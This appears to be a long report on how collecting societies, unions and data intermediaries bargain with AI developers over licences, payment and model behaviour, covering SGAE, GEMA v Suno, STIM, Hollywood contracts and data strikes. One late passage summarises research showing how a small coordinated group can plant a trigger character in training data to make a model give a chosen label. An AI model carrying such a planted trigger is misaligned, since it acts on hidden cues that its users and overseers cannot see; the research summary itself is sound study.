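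Publishing information helped less. Newspapers had reported the wheel's share of the television money before the 2019 vote, but turnout was still low. VG Wort's distribution plan had been public for years. Transparency helps those who already have the time, knowledge and power to use it, such as a ministry, a multinational publisher or Martin Vogel. The directive requires societies to publish their own figures, but an audit of those figures will not reveal that a channel played a song only to draw royalties.

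The European Commission reviewed the directive in 2021 and reported progress in governance and transparency. Many countries had adopted the rules late, so the review could draw on only a few years of experience. It would also be hard for a before-and-after comparison to separate the directive's effects from those of streaming, whose growth changed both the societies' income and the data they receive.

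### Can members leave for a rival?

A songwriter who cannot outvote the insiders might join another society instead. Unison, a private rights manager in Barcelona, was founded in 2017 to give Spanish members that choice. According to Complete Music Update (2024), the scandals made many songwriters and publishers want to move, but SGAE made moving very difficult. Its contracts required members to entrust it with all their rights, so they could not move the rights for one kind of use and leave the rest with SGAE.

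In May 2019 the CNMC fined SGAE about €2.95 million for abusing its dominant position. SGAE appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, where Unison and Atresmedia appeared on the CNMC's side (Audiencia Nacional, 2023). The court annulled the fine because it concluded that by 2018 SGAE no longer dominated the market for managing rights in audiovisual works. Santos (2026) reports in *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE* that Spain's Supreme Court has now overturned that judgment and sent the case back, so it remains unresolved more than seven years after the fine.

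Unison had more success with its own claim for damages. In February 2024 a Barcelona appeals court found that SGAE had abused its position to stop members from switching, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Barcelona appeals court rules that Spanish authors' society SGAE 'abused its position'*. Complete Music Update says SGAE had more or less removed the obstacles to switching by then, so the long dispute may have helped members even without a final ruling on the fine.

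SGAE's prices also made it hard for rivals to grow. In June 2024 the CNMC fined it €6.4 million over its flat-rate tariffs for broadcasters (CNMC, 2024). A station on a flat rate saves nothing by playing less SGAE music, so anything it pays a rival is an added cost. If a station pays SGAE €100,000 a year and moves a tenth of its airtime to music from Unison, it still owes SGAE €100,000. A tariff based on use would cut that bill to €90,000 and leave €10,000 for Unison. A blanket licence is convenient for users such as pubs, but it can help keep a monopoly in place if its price doesn't vary with use.

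Competition mainly helps members whose work customers cannot do without. When the major publishers threatened to leave SGAE, CISAC and the ministry had to take notice, because a Spanish licence without their songs would have been worth far less. A songwriter with €200 in royalties could not have exerted that pressure by leaving. As Hirschman's account of exit would predict, the members best able to force a reform were also the first to try to leave. If they had left, the remaining members would have had less money to defend and fewer allies with lawyers. The reforms they obtained also moved money toward their own catalogues, which was probably fairer than the wheel but meant that one group of powerful members had helped to defeat another.

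A rival society may also belong to the customers. American broadcasters founded BMI in 1939 because they objected to the fees charged by ASCAP, then the dominant society. For much of 1941, most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs and relied on BMI's catalogue and music whose copyright had expired. ASCAP then accepted lower rates. The rivalry helped many country and blues songwriters, whom ASCAP had neglected and BMI welcomed, but it also showed that customers can create a seller they would rather deal with. An AI developer that disliked the housing lawyers' condition on eviction letters could likewise sponsor a second society of legal writers that asked only for money. Tenants would then lose the benefit of the condition, even though lawyers would have a choice of societies.

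### How common is capture?

Scandals are a poor sample for judging collecting societies. Newspapers rarely report when a society pays its members correctly, so a list of scandals will make the societies look worse than they are. It may also miss quiet forms of capture, such as members weighting the formula for distributing royalties in their own favour. We therefore can't estimate from SGAE, VG Wort and ECAD what share of societies insiders control.

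Broader evidence suggests that slow payment is more common than theft. When the European Commission proposed its directive in 2012, it found that the major European societies owed rightholders about €3.6 billion at the end of 2010. Some of that was on its way to members, but between 5 and 10 percent of what societies collected was still unpaid three years after collection.

Costs are easier to compare, but they are weaker evidence of who is in control. SGAE's administration fee of 16.57 percent in 2025 was not far above GEMA's costs of 14.1 percent, and some of the gap may reflect differences in what they license and how they count costs. A captured society could have low costs and still send the money to the wrong people. A useful comparison would cover many societies and record election turnout, how often sitting board members lose, how much of the income goes to people on the board, and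 how closely payments follow independent measures of use. Handle and Watt complain that systematic research on the societies is scarce, and it is particularly scarce on these measures.

The Performing Right Society in Britain, now part of PRS for Music, is an example of reform at a society that insiders had not looted. In the 1990s it had to write off a failed computer system, and the band U2 challenged the way it handled royalties from live concerts. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission closely examined the society's books and rules at the request of members who were rich enough to complain, and reported in 1996. It criticized the society's management and accountability to members and recommended changes, but it accepted that a single society had advantages, and the society was not broken up.

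## What have representative bodies obtained from AI developers so far?

Collecting societies, data intermediaries and unions have won payment, some control over which works developers may use, and a few limits on AI products. None of their published agreements appears to set general rules for how a model responds to users or describes other people.

The housing lawyers' society could ask an AI developer for five kinds of terms. The first three are payment, control over which articles the developer may use and for which model, and reports on how the model used them. The fourth is a limit on outputs, such as forbidding the chatbot to reproduce a whole article. The fifth, and the only one that would help the bricklayer much, is a wider rule of behavior, such as a duty to tell every landlord that a tenant can contest an eviction.

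### What collecting societies sell to AI companies

GEMA proposed a licence in 2024 for companies whose models generate music. Under GEMA's *Two components*, a company would pay 30 percent of its net income from the model, whether it used the songs for initial training or for fine-tuning. Rightholders would also share in what the generated music earned later, for example when a supermarket played it as background music.

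Under a 2025 licence with Songfox that relies on attribution software, Sweden's STIM charges both for training and for the use of music that the model generates, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. STIM treated the deal as a trial and deliberately limited the number of works in it.

Two other terms give STIM more control. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, the licence covers one version of a model, so a company needs another licence to train the next version. The company can distribute the generated music through subscription services but needs separate licences for television, radio, films and advertising. This gives some protection to a songwriter who objects to their work influencing a jingle for a betting advert, though STIM could still sell the advertising licence.

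In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses the copying of published text, has developed a licence designed to cover AI training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents while it answers. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* reports that the scheme opened in March 2026, when publishers were invited to opt in. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* adds that developers will pay a fee, get the works from an online store and follow usage guidelines.

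The CLA also has some influence over AI developers that have no agreement with it. Since May 2025, its licence for ordinary businesses has let their staff put licensed works into AI prompts. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the licence covers only tools that do not use prompts to train the underlying model. An accountant who wants to summarize a journal article under the licence must therefore choose a tool whose developer has agreed not to train on it. This puts a little pressure on developers over how they use data, but does not affect what the summary says.

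GEMA's newest product comes closer to controlling outputs. In July 2026 it launched PLAI, a dataset that combines recordings, descriptions of them and the rights needed to train on them. Interspace Music's *GEMA Launches PLAI, a Licensed Music Dataset for AI Training* reports that it contains 178,000 audio files and data from 57,000 works. GEMA intends it for tools that help musicians and whose output does not compete with the music in the dataset, which excludes pop song generators. The first customer, Klangio, makes software that turns recordings into sheet music.

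Such licences are still uncommon. Most EU governments that answered a questionnaire about AI and copyright said developers were unwilling to negotiate with collecting societies over training, according to a summary seen by MLex, a regulatory news service. The societies had supplied information for many of the replies, so this is partly their own account of why they had sold so few licences. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK parliamentary committee that the deals developers do make tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers or news organizations. The CLA's licence is meant for the writers and publishers left out of those deals.

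### When does a developer need permission?

A collecting society can sell a licence only for uses that the law doesn't already allow. Since 2019, EU law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large amounts of material. Rightholders can opt out of commercial mining by reserving their rights, but they cannot opt out of mining by research organizations and libraries for scientific research. Courts have yet to settle how far these exceptions cover training generative AI.

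GEMA went to court to establish that developers need its permission. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics by GEMA's members without a licence. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

The second case was against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. It concerned six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that Suno took recordings from YouTube by bypassing the site's copy protection and used them to train its model in the United States. GEMA gave the model simple prompts with a song's title, lyrics and style, repeated each prompt between four and 176 times, and recorded the outputs that most resembled the original.

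On 31 July 2026 the court largely ruled for GEMA. Suno had argued that its model learns from songs without storing them. The judge, Elke Schwager, replied that copyright could not disappear between training and a recognizable copy at the end, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. The court held that the mining exception did not cover the copies inside the model and that, in any case, Suno had not obtained the songs lawfully.

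The court prohibited Suno from training on the six songs, even in the United States, and from reproducing them in its model or making them available through its service. Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringements and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. The judgment was not final in August 2026, and Suno said it was considering an appeal.

The order changes what a model may output, which no collecting society had obtained from a large AI company by negotiation. But it covers only six songs, including "Daddy Cool", and does not prevent a model from writing an abusive song about somebody's neighbour. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, also cautions that existing models may have absorbed such works long ago. GEMA wants the judgments to lead to sales, and its explanation of the lawsuits says it does not seek to prevent AI systems from using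 its members' works in general.

About two weeks after the ruling, Suno announced a licence with BMG, a large German music company. Given the timing, the lawsuit may have helped, though the two companies could have been negotiating for months. If so, it first benefited a company with its own catalogue and lawyers, while GEMA's ordinary members still had no deal.

A body that wanted to check a model's behavior could also repeat prompts, as GEMA did. Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will mention tenants' defences to every landlord who asks for an eviction notice, but the chatbot omits them one time in fifty. Four tests would have only an 8 percent chance of catching the omission, while 176 tests would have a 97 percent chance. The housing lawyers should count all the failures, whereas GEMA could select its most striking results because it only had to show that the model could reproduce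 the songs.

A case at the European Court of Justice could affect all these licences. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had drawn on its news articles to answer users. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court but does not bind it, treats training and retrieval separately. Szpunar finds that training involves copying protected works. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. If the judges agree, they could rule on retrieval and leave the dispute over training open.

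Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, raises the opposite concern in *Licensing works for AI* (2026), that collecting societies sell permission to people who already have it. She examines how Nordic societies extend their licences to uses that copyright exceptions already allow, and asks whether this is compatible with the EU's 2014 directive, which requires societies to negotiate in good faith. She accepts that the scope of the text and data mining exceptions is uncertain, but sees no need for permission where an exception clearly applies.

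For example, a university that subscribes to a newspaper archive may let a computer search it for changes in how journalists write about housing. If the price of a society's licence covers that search, the university pays for something the law already lets it do. The Nordic music societies take a very broad view of what needs a licence. In a joint position published by STIM, they state that developing and selling any AI model, service or built-in tool requires agreements with rightholders.

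Library campaigners share Still's concern. In *Apply AI?*, Wyber (2026) asks what will happen if researchers and businesses have to get another licence and pay again to use AI on material they can already read lawfully.

The societies can reply that a buyer may want certainty while the courts are undecided, and that many of their members have opted out, so commercial mining of their work requires a licence. That is a fair defence of selling licences to companies that train music generators, but a much weaker one for the university, because nobody can opt out of scientific mining. Overcharging would also undermine any society that hoped to set conditions on model behavior, since a developer can ignore the conditions of a licence it never needed.

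### Were the members asked?

GEMA opted out of text and data mining for all its members at once. GEMA's *Text and data mining* explains that GEMA had already arranged for members to assign it the right to do so. Members therefore did not have to do anything, and GEMA did not need to ask them. This probably suited most of them, because opting out kept open the possibility of payment.

AI dominated the debates at GEMA's three-day members' assembly in 2024, according to the society's annual report. But this doesn't mean that members voted on it, and under GEMA's statutes the supervisory board decides on tariffs.

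STIM's members voted at their general meeting in May 2026 to add AI as a separate category of rights, which STIM has managed for all of them since 1 June. Members can withdraw this category without withdrawing their other rights. Those who don't withdraw it must still approve each work before STIM can license it for AI (STIM, 2026). A songwriter with 40 songs might approve three and refuse the rest, and STIM would continue to monitor her rights in all 40.

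The vote came months after the first licence, but members had to opt in to that licence too. STIM's members have a collective vote on the system and an individual veto over the use of their own songs, which is more than GEMA's associates have. Neither gives them a say in what the model does with a song once they have approved its use, so a songwriter who objects to one of the licensee's practices can only refuse to opt in.

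In the UK, publishers were asked to opt in to the first phase of the text licence. The authors' society ALCS helped to develop the scheme, but if a novelist's publisher opts in, her existing contract may already determine whether her work is included.

Danish law allows extended collective licences, which apply a copyright society's agreement to rightholders it does not represent, though they can usually opt out. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) reports that the Danish culture ministry first approved one for text and data mining and AI tools in December 2025. With such a licence, a developer does not have to search for thousands of small rightholders, but a Danish blogger could have her work licensed by an organization whose board she has no vote in.

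### Licences that nobody can refuse

Some proposals would replace consent with guaranteed payment through a statutory licence, which is permission that the law grants for a fee and the rightholder cannot refuse. Open Future, a European think tank, published one such plan in November 2026.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that any company selling access to an AI model in the EU pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales into a single European fund, if it trained the model on publicly available content. This would apply regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. In return, rightholders could no longer opt out of training on publicly available content. Research and the release of open models would be free, but a company that sold access to an open model would have to pay.

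Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. They could not sign this share away, so publishers could not take it by demanding all rights in a contract. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and projects that publish open knowledge. Open Future leaves the percentages for discussion. At a rate of 5 percent, a developer that earned €200 million from model access in the EU would pay €10 million. If 30 percent of that went to libraries and the other institutions, they would receive €3 million and the collecting societies would distribute €7 million.

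Open Future argues that individual licences cannot cover most of the material that models learn from, and that existing deals leave out small creators and small developers. It consulted two European developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had called for a levy earlier that year. A predictable fee may well suit such companies better than negotiating thousands of licences or facing a lawsuit in Munich.

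Rightholders could still keep developers out by putting their work behind a paywall. That would be a poor choice for the housing lawyers, who publish their articles for free because they want tenants to read them. A paywall would shut out the bricklayer too. If the articles stayed free, the lawyers could claim some money but couldn't attach a condition about evictions, because they could no longer refuse to let developers use their work.

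Creative Commons, the organization behind the licences that let authors share their work freely, would also charge a levy. Its *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a general fund for the open information ecosystem, with nobody having a personal right to the proceeds. The fund would therefore not need to work out what each article was worth, much like the public trust that Chan and colleagues suggested. *Key Issues* also proposes a European register to make opt-outs easier to use, whereas Open Future would end opt-outs for public content.

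In December 2025 a committee set up by India's department for industry and internal trade proposed a broader scheme, under which developers would get a mandatory licence to train on any work they can lawfully access. Creators could not withhold their works. A central body made up of collecting societies would gather the royalties, and a government-appointed committee would set the rates, probably as a share of revenue. Developers would pay only once they made money from a model.

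Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and preferred an exception for data mining. The committee published its plan as a working paper for comment, and implementing it would require amending the Copyright Act.

The Indian plan takes more control away from contributors than Open Future's does. Under both, legislators or officials would set the terms of training, so contributors could influence those terms only by lobbying or voting in ordinary elections. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* examines voluntary, statutory and extended licences and finds significant structural limitations in each.

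### Fifteen choirs and a dataset

A project with amateur singers gave contributors the most detailed say over their data. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook for training AI, and 15 community choirs across the UK recorded it. The artists worked with the French music research institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI to train models on the recordings, for an exhibition that opened at London's Serpentine gallery in autumn 2024.

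*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the singers influenced what would happen to the recordings next. A data intermediary made up of Serpentine curators, legal experts and a "data steward" acted for the choirs. The steward first held open meetings on Zoom to explain how the models would learn from the recordings and to ask where the singers wanted more information or control. She then surveyed the singers on how they wanted others to use the recordings and how they wanted to make decisions.

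The answers depended heavily on who would use the recordings. Of those who replied, 4 percent were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training one. More than 92 percent were interested in credit for their choir, and 34 percent in credit for themselves. Many also disliked hearing their singing called "data", which some found "dehumanising". An ordinary opt-out would have missed most of this, because singers could only have said whether developers may use a recording, not which developers or for what purpose.

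It is unclear how many people the survey represents. Ding and colleagues report "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which would mean more than 1,500 responses, but they put the number of singers in the hundreds. They probably mean just over 100 responses in total.

The intermediary also used Polis, a website that lets people agree or disagree with short statements and groups those who vote alike. The organizers wrote 20 statements about possible users and uses, and 37 singers cast more than 700 votes. Two of the three resulting groups were wary of public sharing and commercial use, while the third was less concerned. About 80 percent supported non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms. Ninety percent agreed that the intermediary should share the dataset with users who comply with the licence, though probably few people would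 want to share it with users who don't.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a standard Creative Commons licence with those three conditions would fit the singers' preferences, but the fit is imperfect. Such a licence lets anyone who receives the dataset pass it on for non-commercial purposes, and two of the groups were wary of this kind of public sharing. The licence's conditions also apply only where copyright or a similar right requires permission, so a developer covered by an exception could ignore them. Finally, 80 percent of 37 voters is about 30 people, too few to be confident that their views represent those of hundreds of singers.

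The legal arrangements were stronger than the voting. The intermediary operates legally through Serpentine's own company, so it can sign contracts, license the dataset to others and enforce the terms. Singers sign a Performance Rights Agreement, which uses their rights as performers to control who may use the data and for what, and to set rules on security, credit and pay. Soloists, whose voices could identify them, can also let the intermediary exercise their data protection rights. This is close to what Delacroix and Lawrence wanted from a data trust, and Delacroix's research centre supported the project.

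However, the singers had no vote on who would represent them. Serpentine commissioned the exhibition, supplied curators to the intermediary and owned the company that held the intermediary's powers, so it represented the choirs while also having an interest in the model. The steward, Jennifer Ding, is the paper's first author, so the organizers were reporting on their own experiment. When she and her colleagues wrote it, the preferences had shaped the draft contracts but had not yet changed any developer's plans. Negotiations with developers over licences and release were still to come.

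It was also easier to include the people affected than it would be for a chatbot. The people most affected by a choral model are probably singers, and many of those whose voices were in it had a chance to take part. Inclusion is harder in the other planned project of this kind, in which RadicalxChange and the OpenMined Foundation are building an intermediary for news organizations. Its tool lets publishers manage who may train or fine-tune a model on their articles, but such a model also affects readers and the people in the stories.

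### Letting each community set its own terms

Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI data that opened in November 2025, lets the supplier of each dataset set the terms. It grew partly out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which more than half a million volunteers donated voice recordings. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), some of the communities that contributed began to ask who benefited when AI companies used data they had given away.

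The marketplace hosts hundreds of datasets in over 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and newspapers in Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Suppliers can share a dataset openly, ask for credit, allow only education or research use, restrict it to certain countries, or charge for it. They can also approve each request for access. If they charge, they keep the whole fee, and the developer pays the platform separately.

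This could give a small language community real control, because a developer may have nowhere else to find good recordings of Mada. But the people who supply a dataset may not represent everyone who speaks the language. For example, a newspaper can license its Romansh archive without asking its readers, and the marketplace checks whether suppliers hold the rights, not whether speakers agree.

E.M. Lewis-Jong, who founded the collective, hopes to encourage collective bargaining, but each supplier currently sets its terms alone. If ten groups offer recordings of the same language, a developer can choose the cheapest, which is the problem Vincent and colleagues wanted intermediaries to solve. The collective is a British social enterprise with an initial commitment of $10 million from the Mozilla Foundation, so it does not yet depend on sales. It lets suppliers choose who may use their data and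 for what purpose. A community could restrict its recordings to education, for example, but that would not determine how a language tutor trained on them corrects a child.

### Writers and actors in Hollywood

American screenwriters and actors negotiated over AI with the film studios, which use AI tools but mostly do not build the models. Both groups went on strike in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118.

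The writers' contract established that AI cannot be a writer. Suppose a studio has a chatbot draft a script and hires a screenwriter to improve it. Without the contract, the studio might call her work a rewrite, which pays less than an original script and could mean sharing the credit. Under the contract, the chatbot's draft does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce her pay or credit. The studio must also tell her that the draft came from AI. She may use AI herself if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require her to.

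The Writers Guild and the studios did not agree on whether studios may use Guild members' scripts to train AI. The Guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. The studios did agree to meet with the Guild regularly to discuss how they were using AI.

The actors' contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. A studio that scans an actress for one film must describe the intended use in reasonable detail and get her consent. If it wants the replica for a sequel, it must ask and pay her again. The contract makes exceptions for uses such as satire. A studio that plans to replace human actors with an entirely artificial performer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

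Members of both unions elect their leaders and voted on the contracts. The writers approved theirs with 99 percent of the vote. The actors approved theirs with 78 percent, on a turnout of about 38 percent, and some opponents thought the protections against AI were too weak. An actor with one small role and a film star had one vote each, unlike the composers at GEMA or SACEM.

The contracts were due to expire in 2026, the writers' on 1 May and the actors' on 30 June, so the terms the strikes won may differ from what studios must do today. The contracts also bind only the studios that signed them. If a stranger uses an AI model to put an actress's face into a pornographic film, her union's contract covers neither the stranger nor the model, so she needs help from the law or the developer.

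### How far the terms reach

The table sorts these terms by kind. A dash means an arrangement has no prominent term of that kind. People have drawn up or signed the choir dataset arrangement, the actors' and writers' contracts, and the licences. GEMA's 2024 model is an offer, and Open Future's scheme is a proposal.

| Arrangement | Payment | Access to data | Reporting | Limits on outputs | Wider rules of behavior |
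|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' contract (2023) | Protects fees | Left in dispute | Studios disclose AI drafts | AI text cannot count as a writer's work | – |
| Actors' contract (2023) | For use of replicas | – | Notice of artificial performers | Replicas need consent | – |
| GEMA licence model (2024) | 30% of net income, plus later uses | Training and fine-tuning | – | – | – |
| Choir dataset (2024) | Set by agreement with singers | Chosen users and uses | – | – | – |
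| STIM licence (2025) | For training and outputs | One model version | Songs behind each output | Broadcasting, film and adverts need further licences | – |
| Mozilla Data Collective (2025) | If the supplier wants it | Supplier decides | – | – | – |
| UK training licence (2026) | Licence fee | Text from publishers that opt in | – | – | – |
| PLAI (2026) | Licence fee | Curated dataset | – | For tools that do not compete with the music | – |
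| Suno judgment (2026, not final in August) | Damages | No training on six songs | Extent of infringement | No copies of six songs | – |
| Open Future scheme (2026) | Share of EU revenue | All public content | – | – | – |

Five of the ten limit outputs, and none sets a broader rule for model behavior. India's plan also focuses on payment and access. Two of the five are contracts with film studios and one is a court order. Only the other two, the STIM licence and PLAI, were agreed between a representative body and an AI company. The companies involved, Songfox and Klangio, are small and make specialized music products.

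All five limits protect the contributors' own work or income. They stop AI from being used to copy an actress's face or to take a screenwriter's credit or a composer's customers. Members joined these bodies for that protection, so the focus is to be expected, and it doesn't mean they are indifferent to everyone else. GEMA (2024) has published an AI charter that covers cultural diversity as well as fair payment, but it is a statement of principles that binds no developer.

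Some of the contracts could nevertheless include a broader rule. STIM's licence expires with each version of a model, so a collecting society could revise its conditions whenever the developer trained a new one. The actors' contract requires consent for a described use, and the choirs' agreement lists permitted uses. The housing lawyers could borrow from all three and license their articles for one version of a chatbot, for legal information only, on condition that it tells landlords about tenants' defences. But they would need a different kind of report from STIM's, because attribution software might show that their articles had influenced a letter to the bricklayer even if the letter left out his right to contest the eviction.

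## Would contributors have enough leverage to change how a model behaves?

Leverage is what a developer stands to lose if a body refuses to agree. A society of contributors can change how a chatbot behaves only if the developer would lose more from the society's refusal than from making the change. Its chances depend on whether its members can legally refuse, whether the developer can get the same information elsewhere, how many contributors refuse together, and whether they know what the developer has already used.

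### When a deal becomes possible

Suppose the housing lawyers' society asks a developer to have its chatbot tell every landlord who wants an eviction notice that the tenant can contest it. The developer expects this to cost £5 million, mostly because some letting agencies would switch to a rival. If it refuses, the society can withhold its members' articles, which would make the chatbot slightly worse at answering housing questions and lose the developer £2 million. The developer refuses because it would lose less money that way.

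Now suppose the developer has already trained a model on the articles without permission. It estimates a 20 percent chance of losing in court and a £50 million cost if it loses, so its expected legal cost is £10 million. The society offers to drop its claim as part of the deal. Refusing would now cost the developer £12 million, so it gains from accepting, and the two sides have £7 million to bargain over.

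| Situation | Loss of data | Expected legal cost | Total cost of refusing | Would it accept a £5 million change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The society withholds its articles | £2m | £0 | £2m | No |
| The society also has a claim over past training | £2m | £10m | £12m | Yes |
| A statutory licence covers past and future training | £0 | £0 | £0 | No |

The last row shows why compulsory schemes like those proposed for Europe and India would weaken a body that wanted to bargain over model behavior. Under a statutory licence, the developer keeps the articles and faces no lawsuit. It owes the same fee whether or not its chatbot mentions tenants' defences, so the fee gives it no reason to agree to mention them.

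The legal cost counts in this example only because the developer cannot undo its past training. If it had never used the articles, it could leave them out and lose only £2 million. The society can therefore use a lawsuit as leverage only once. After the settlement, the developer has only £2 million to lose in negotiations over the next model, and it can drop the condition. The lawyers would do better to release the developer from the claim only for as long as it keeps its promise.

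Even a society with plenty of leverage may prefer to use it to get more money. The developer in the second row would pay up to £12 million for a licence without conditions, but only £7 million for one that includes the warning to landlords. Members who insist on the warning could give up £5 million.

A society with little leverage could still win cheap changes. If few letting agencies cared about the warning and it cost the developer only £1 million, threatening to withhold the articles would be enough to get it added. But the developer might worry that hundreds of other groups would then ask for their own conditions.

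### Data strikes

Most of the research on withholding data has used simulations. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested what would happen to a film recommendation system if some users went on strike by deleting their ratings. They used one dataset with a million ratings from 6,040 people and another with 20 times as many. For each size of strike, they removed a random group of users, retrained the system and measured how many of the films people liked it still recommended. They repeated this 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger.

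In the smaller dataset, ranking films by their average rating, with no personal data, would have found about 76 percent of the films people liked. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 percent. When 30 percent of users went on strike, this fell to 76.7 percent, erasing half of the gain from personalization. In the larger dataset, a strike by the same share of users erased 37 percent of the gain.

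Much of that damage fell on the strikers, who no longer received personal recommendations. For everyone else, the benefit of personalization fell by 25.4 percent in the smaller dataset and by only 4.2 percent in the larger one, because the remaining users' tastes overlapped with the strikers'. The difference between the datasets matters for AI models, which learn from far larger collections. A strike by 30 percent of users would also have required about 55 million subscribers at Netflix, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

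A boycott, in which people stopped using the service, did far more harm. If 30 percent of users left, the share of liked films the system found fell to 53.9 percent. The drop was partly due to the measure, which counted every film a departed user would have liked as a miss, but a company also loses revenue when customers leave. Housing lawyers can withhold articles, but the customers are landlords and letting agencies, who have little reason to boycott a chatbot for being too helpful to landlords.

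Small groups had more effect when their members were alike. When half of the women in the dataset went on strike, the system's performance fell about four times as much for the other women as for the men. For fans of horror films, the ratio was about seven. A specialized group can therefore damage a product in its own field, but it may do the most harm to the people it wants to help, such as tenants who ask a chatbot about their rights.

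The simulations also assumed that the company would retrain its system without the strikers' data, but a developer with a finished language model does not have to. According to *Data Leverage* (2020), the effect of a strike depends on whether the law can force companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. *Flywheels and Bargaining Power*, a guide to pooling data for public AI, adds that strikers cannot cancel permanent licences they have already granted or prevent all copying. It suggests narrower strikes that withhold data a developer doesn't have yet, such as holding back corrections to a chatbot's answers or pausing new releases in a rare language.

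### Steering a model through its data

Contributors could also try to change a model's behavior without the developer's agreement. *A Democratic Data Pipeworks*, another chapter of the same guide, claims that groups can steer models by controlling the flow of data into them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people coordinate small changes to their own data.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) used almost 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform to study a language model trained to label each resume with its owner's skills. Members of a simulated group put an unusual character in their resumes and attached the skill label they wanted the model to learn. In more than 2,000 training runs, fewer than 100 altered resumes were enough to make the model give that label to almost any resume containing the character. If members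 could change only the text, the group needed a few hundred altered resumes.

The mathematics explains how such a small group could succeed. Let α be the share of people in the group and ξ the share of everyone else's data that already contains the group's signal. If the model learns perfectly from its data, the group succeeds at least this often:

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1 percent of people are in the group and the character they use as a signal appears in one in 10,000 other resumes, the guaranteed success rate is 99 percent. It falls to about 50 percent if the character appears in one in 200. The group succeeds because almost no other resumes affect what the model learns about the character.

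The housing lawyers, by contrast, want to change the answer to an ordinary question, and the web is already full of eviction letters that omit defences. They could probably teach a model to mention defences whenever a landlord typed a secret phrase, but landlords wouldn't type it. The developer's later fine-tuning could also override what the model learned from their articles.

Groups have had some success in influencing systems that are closer to everyday products. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants inserted one song into randomly chosen playlists used to train an industry-scale recommendation model. The model then recommended the song more often, with little effect on its other recommendations. This would benefit the singer, but also any record company that paid people to do the same.

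Contributors may also struggle to coordinate. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In some cases the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. A group with 0.25 percent of the population and a 10 percent error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40 percent error rate. A society could help by giving its members software that makes the change for them, but it would also have to watch for infiltrators.

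Several groups may try to influence the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) presents a theory in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree. If the lawyers could steer a chatbot through its data, so could an association of landlords, and neither group would have to consult anyone else, such as the bricklayer. A negotiated rule, unlike influence through data, at least lets people see what has changed.

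Contributors might instead take their data to a competitor. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Libon, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) argues that European and Quebec privacy law entitles people to copies of their chatbot conversations, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A group could give these copies to another developer to train a model that suits the group better. The researchers tested the idea using four sets of exam-style questions to represent four communities. They trained a small model on a larger model's answers, and every community got better results by pooling its data with another community's than by training a model alone.

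The gains were uneven, and real users ask messier questions than those in the tests. A platform might also alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training a rival. But even without any leverage over the original developer, the lawyers could use such a project to give tenants a chatbot that explains their defences, though the landlord would still use the chatbot he prefers.

### What can replace contributors' data?

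The developer in the bargaining example would lose £2 million without the articles. That loss shrinks with each substitute the developer finds, and the evidence suggests that general web text is easy to replace.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what developers lose when they respect websites' requests not to be used for AI. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. A model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and one trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8 percent. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 percent.

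One reason is that other sites republish the same material. Removing blocked sites cut the share of documents with a long passage matching *The New York Times* only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, so about three-quarters of the copying remained. A housing lawyer who blocks crawlers may find that a letting agent has already copied her explanation onto a blog.

The models in this study were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. On one of the ten tests, a well-known set of four-choice exam questions, they scored 32 percent, when guessing would give 25. Tests on models this weak might not show what a stronger model would lose. Fan and colleagues also found that models trained without the blocked sites were worse at recognizing deliberately falsified facts and at using information from tables, and that excluding medical publishers reduced the models' medical knowledge.

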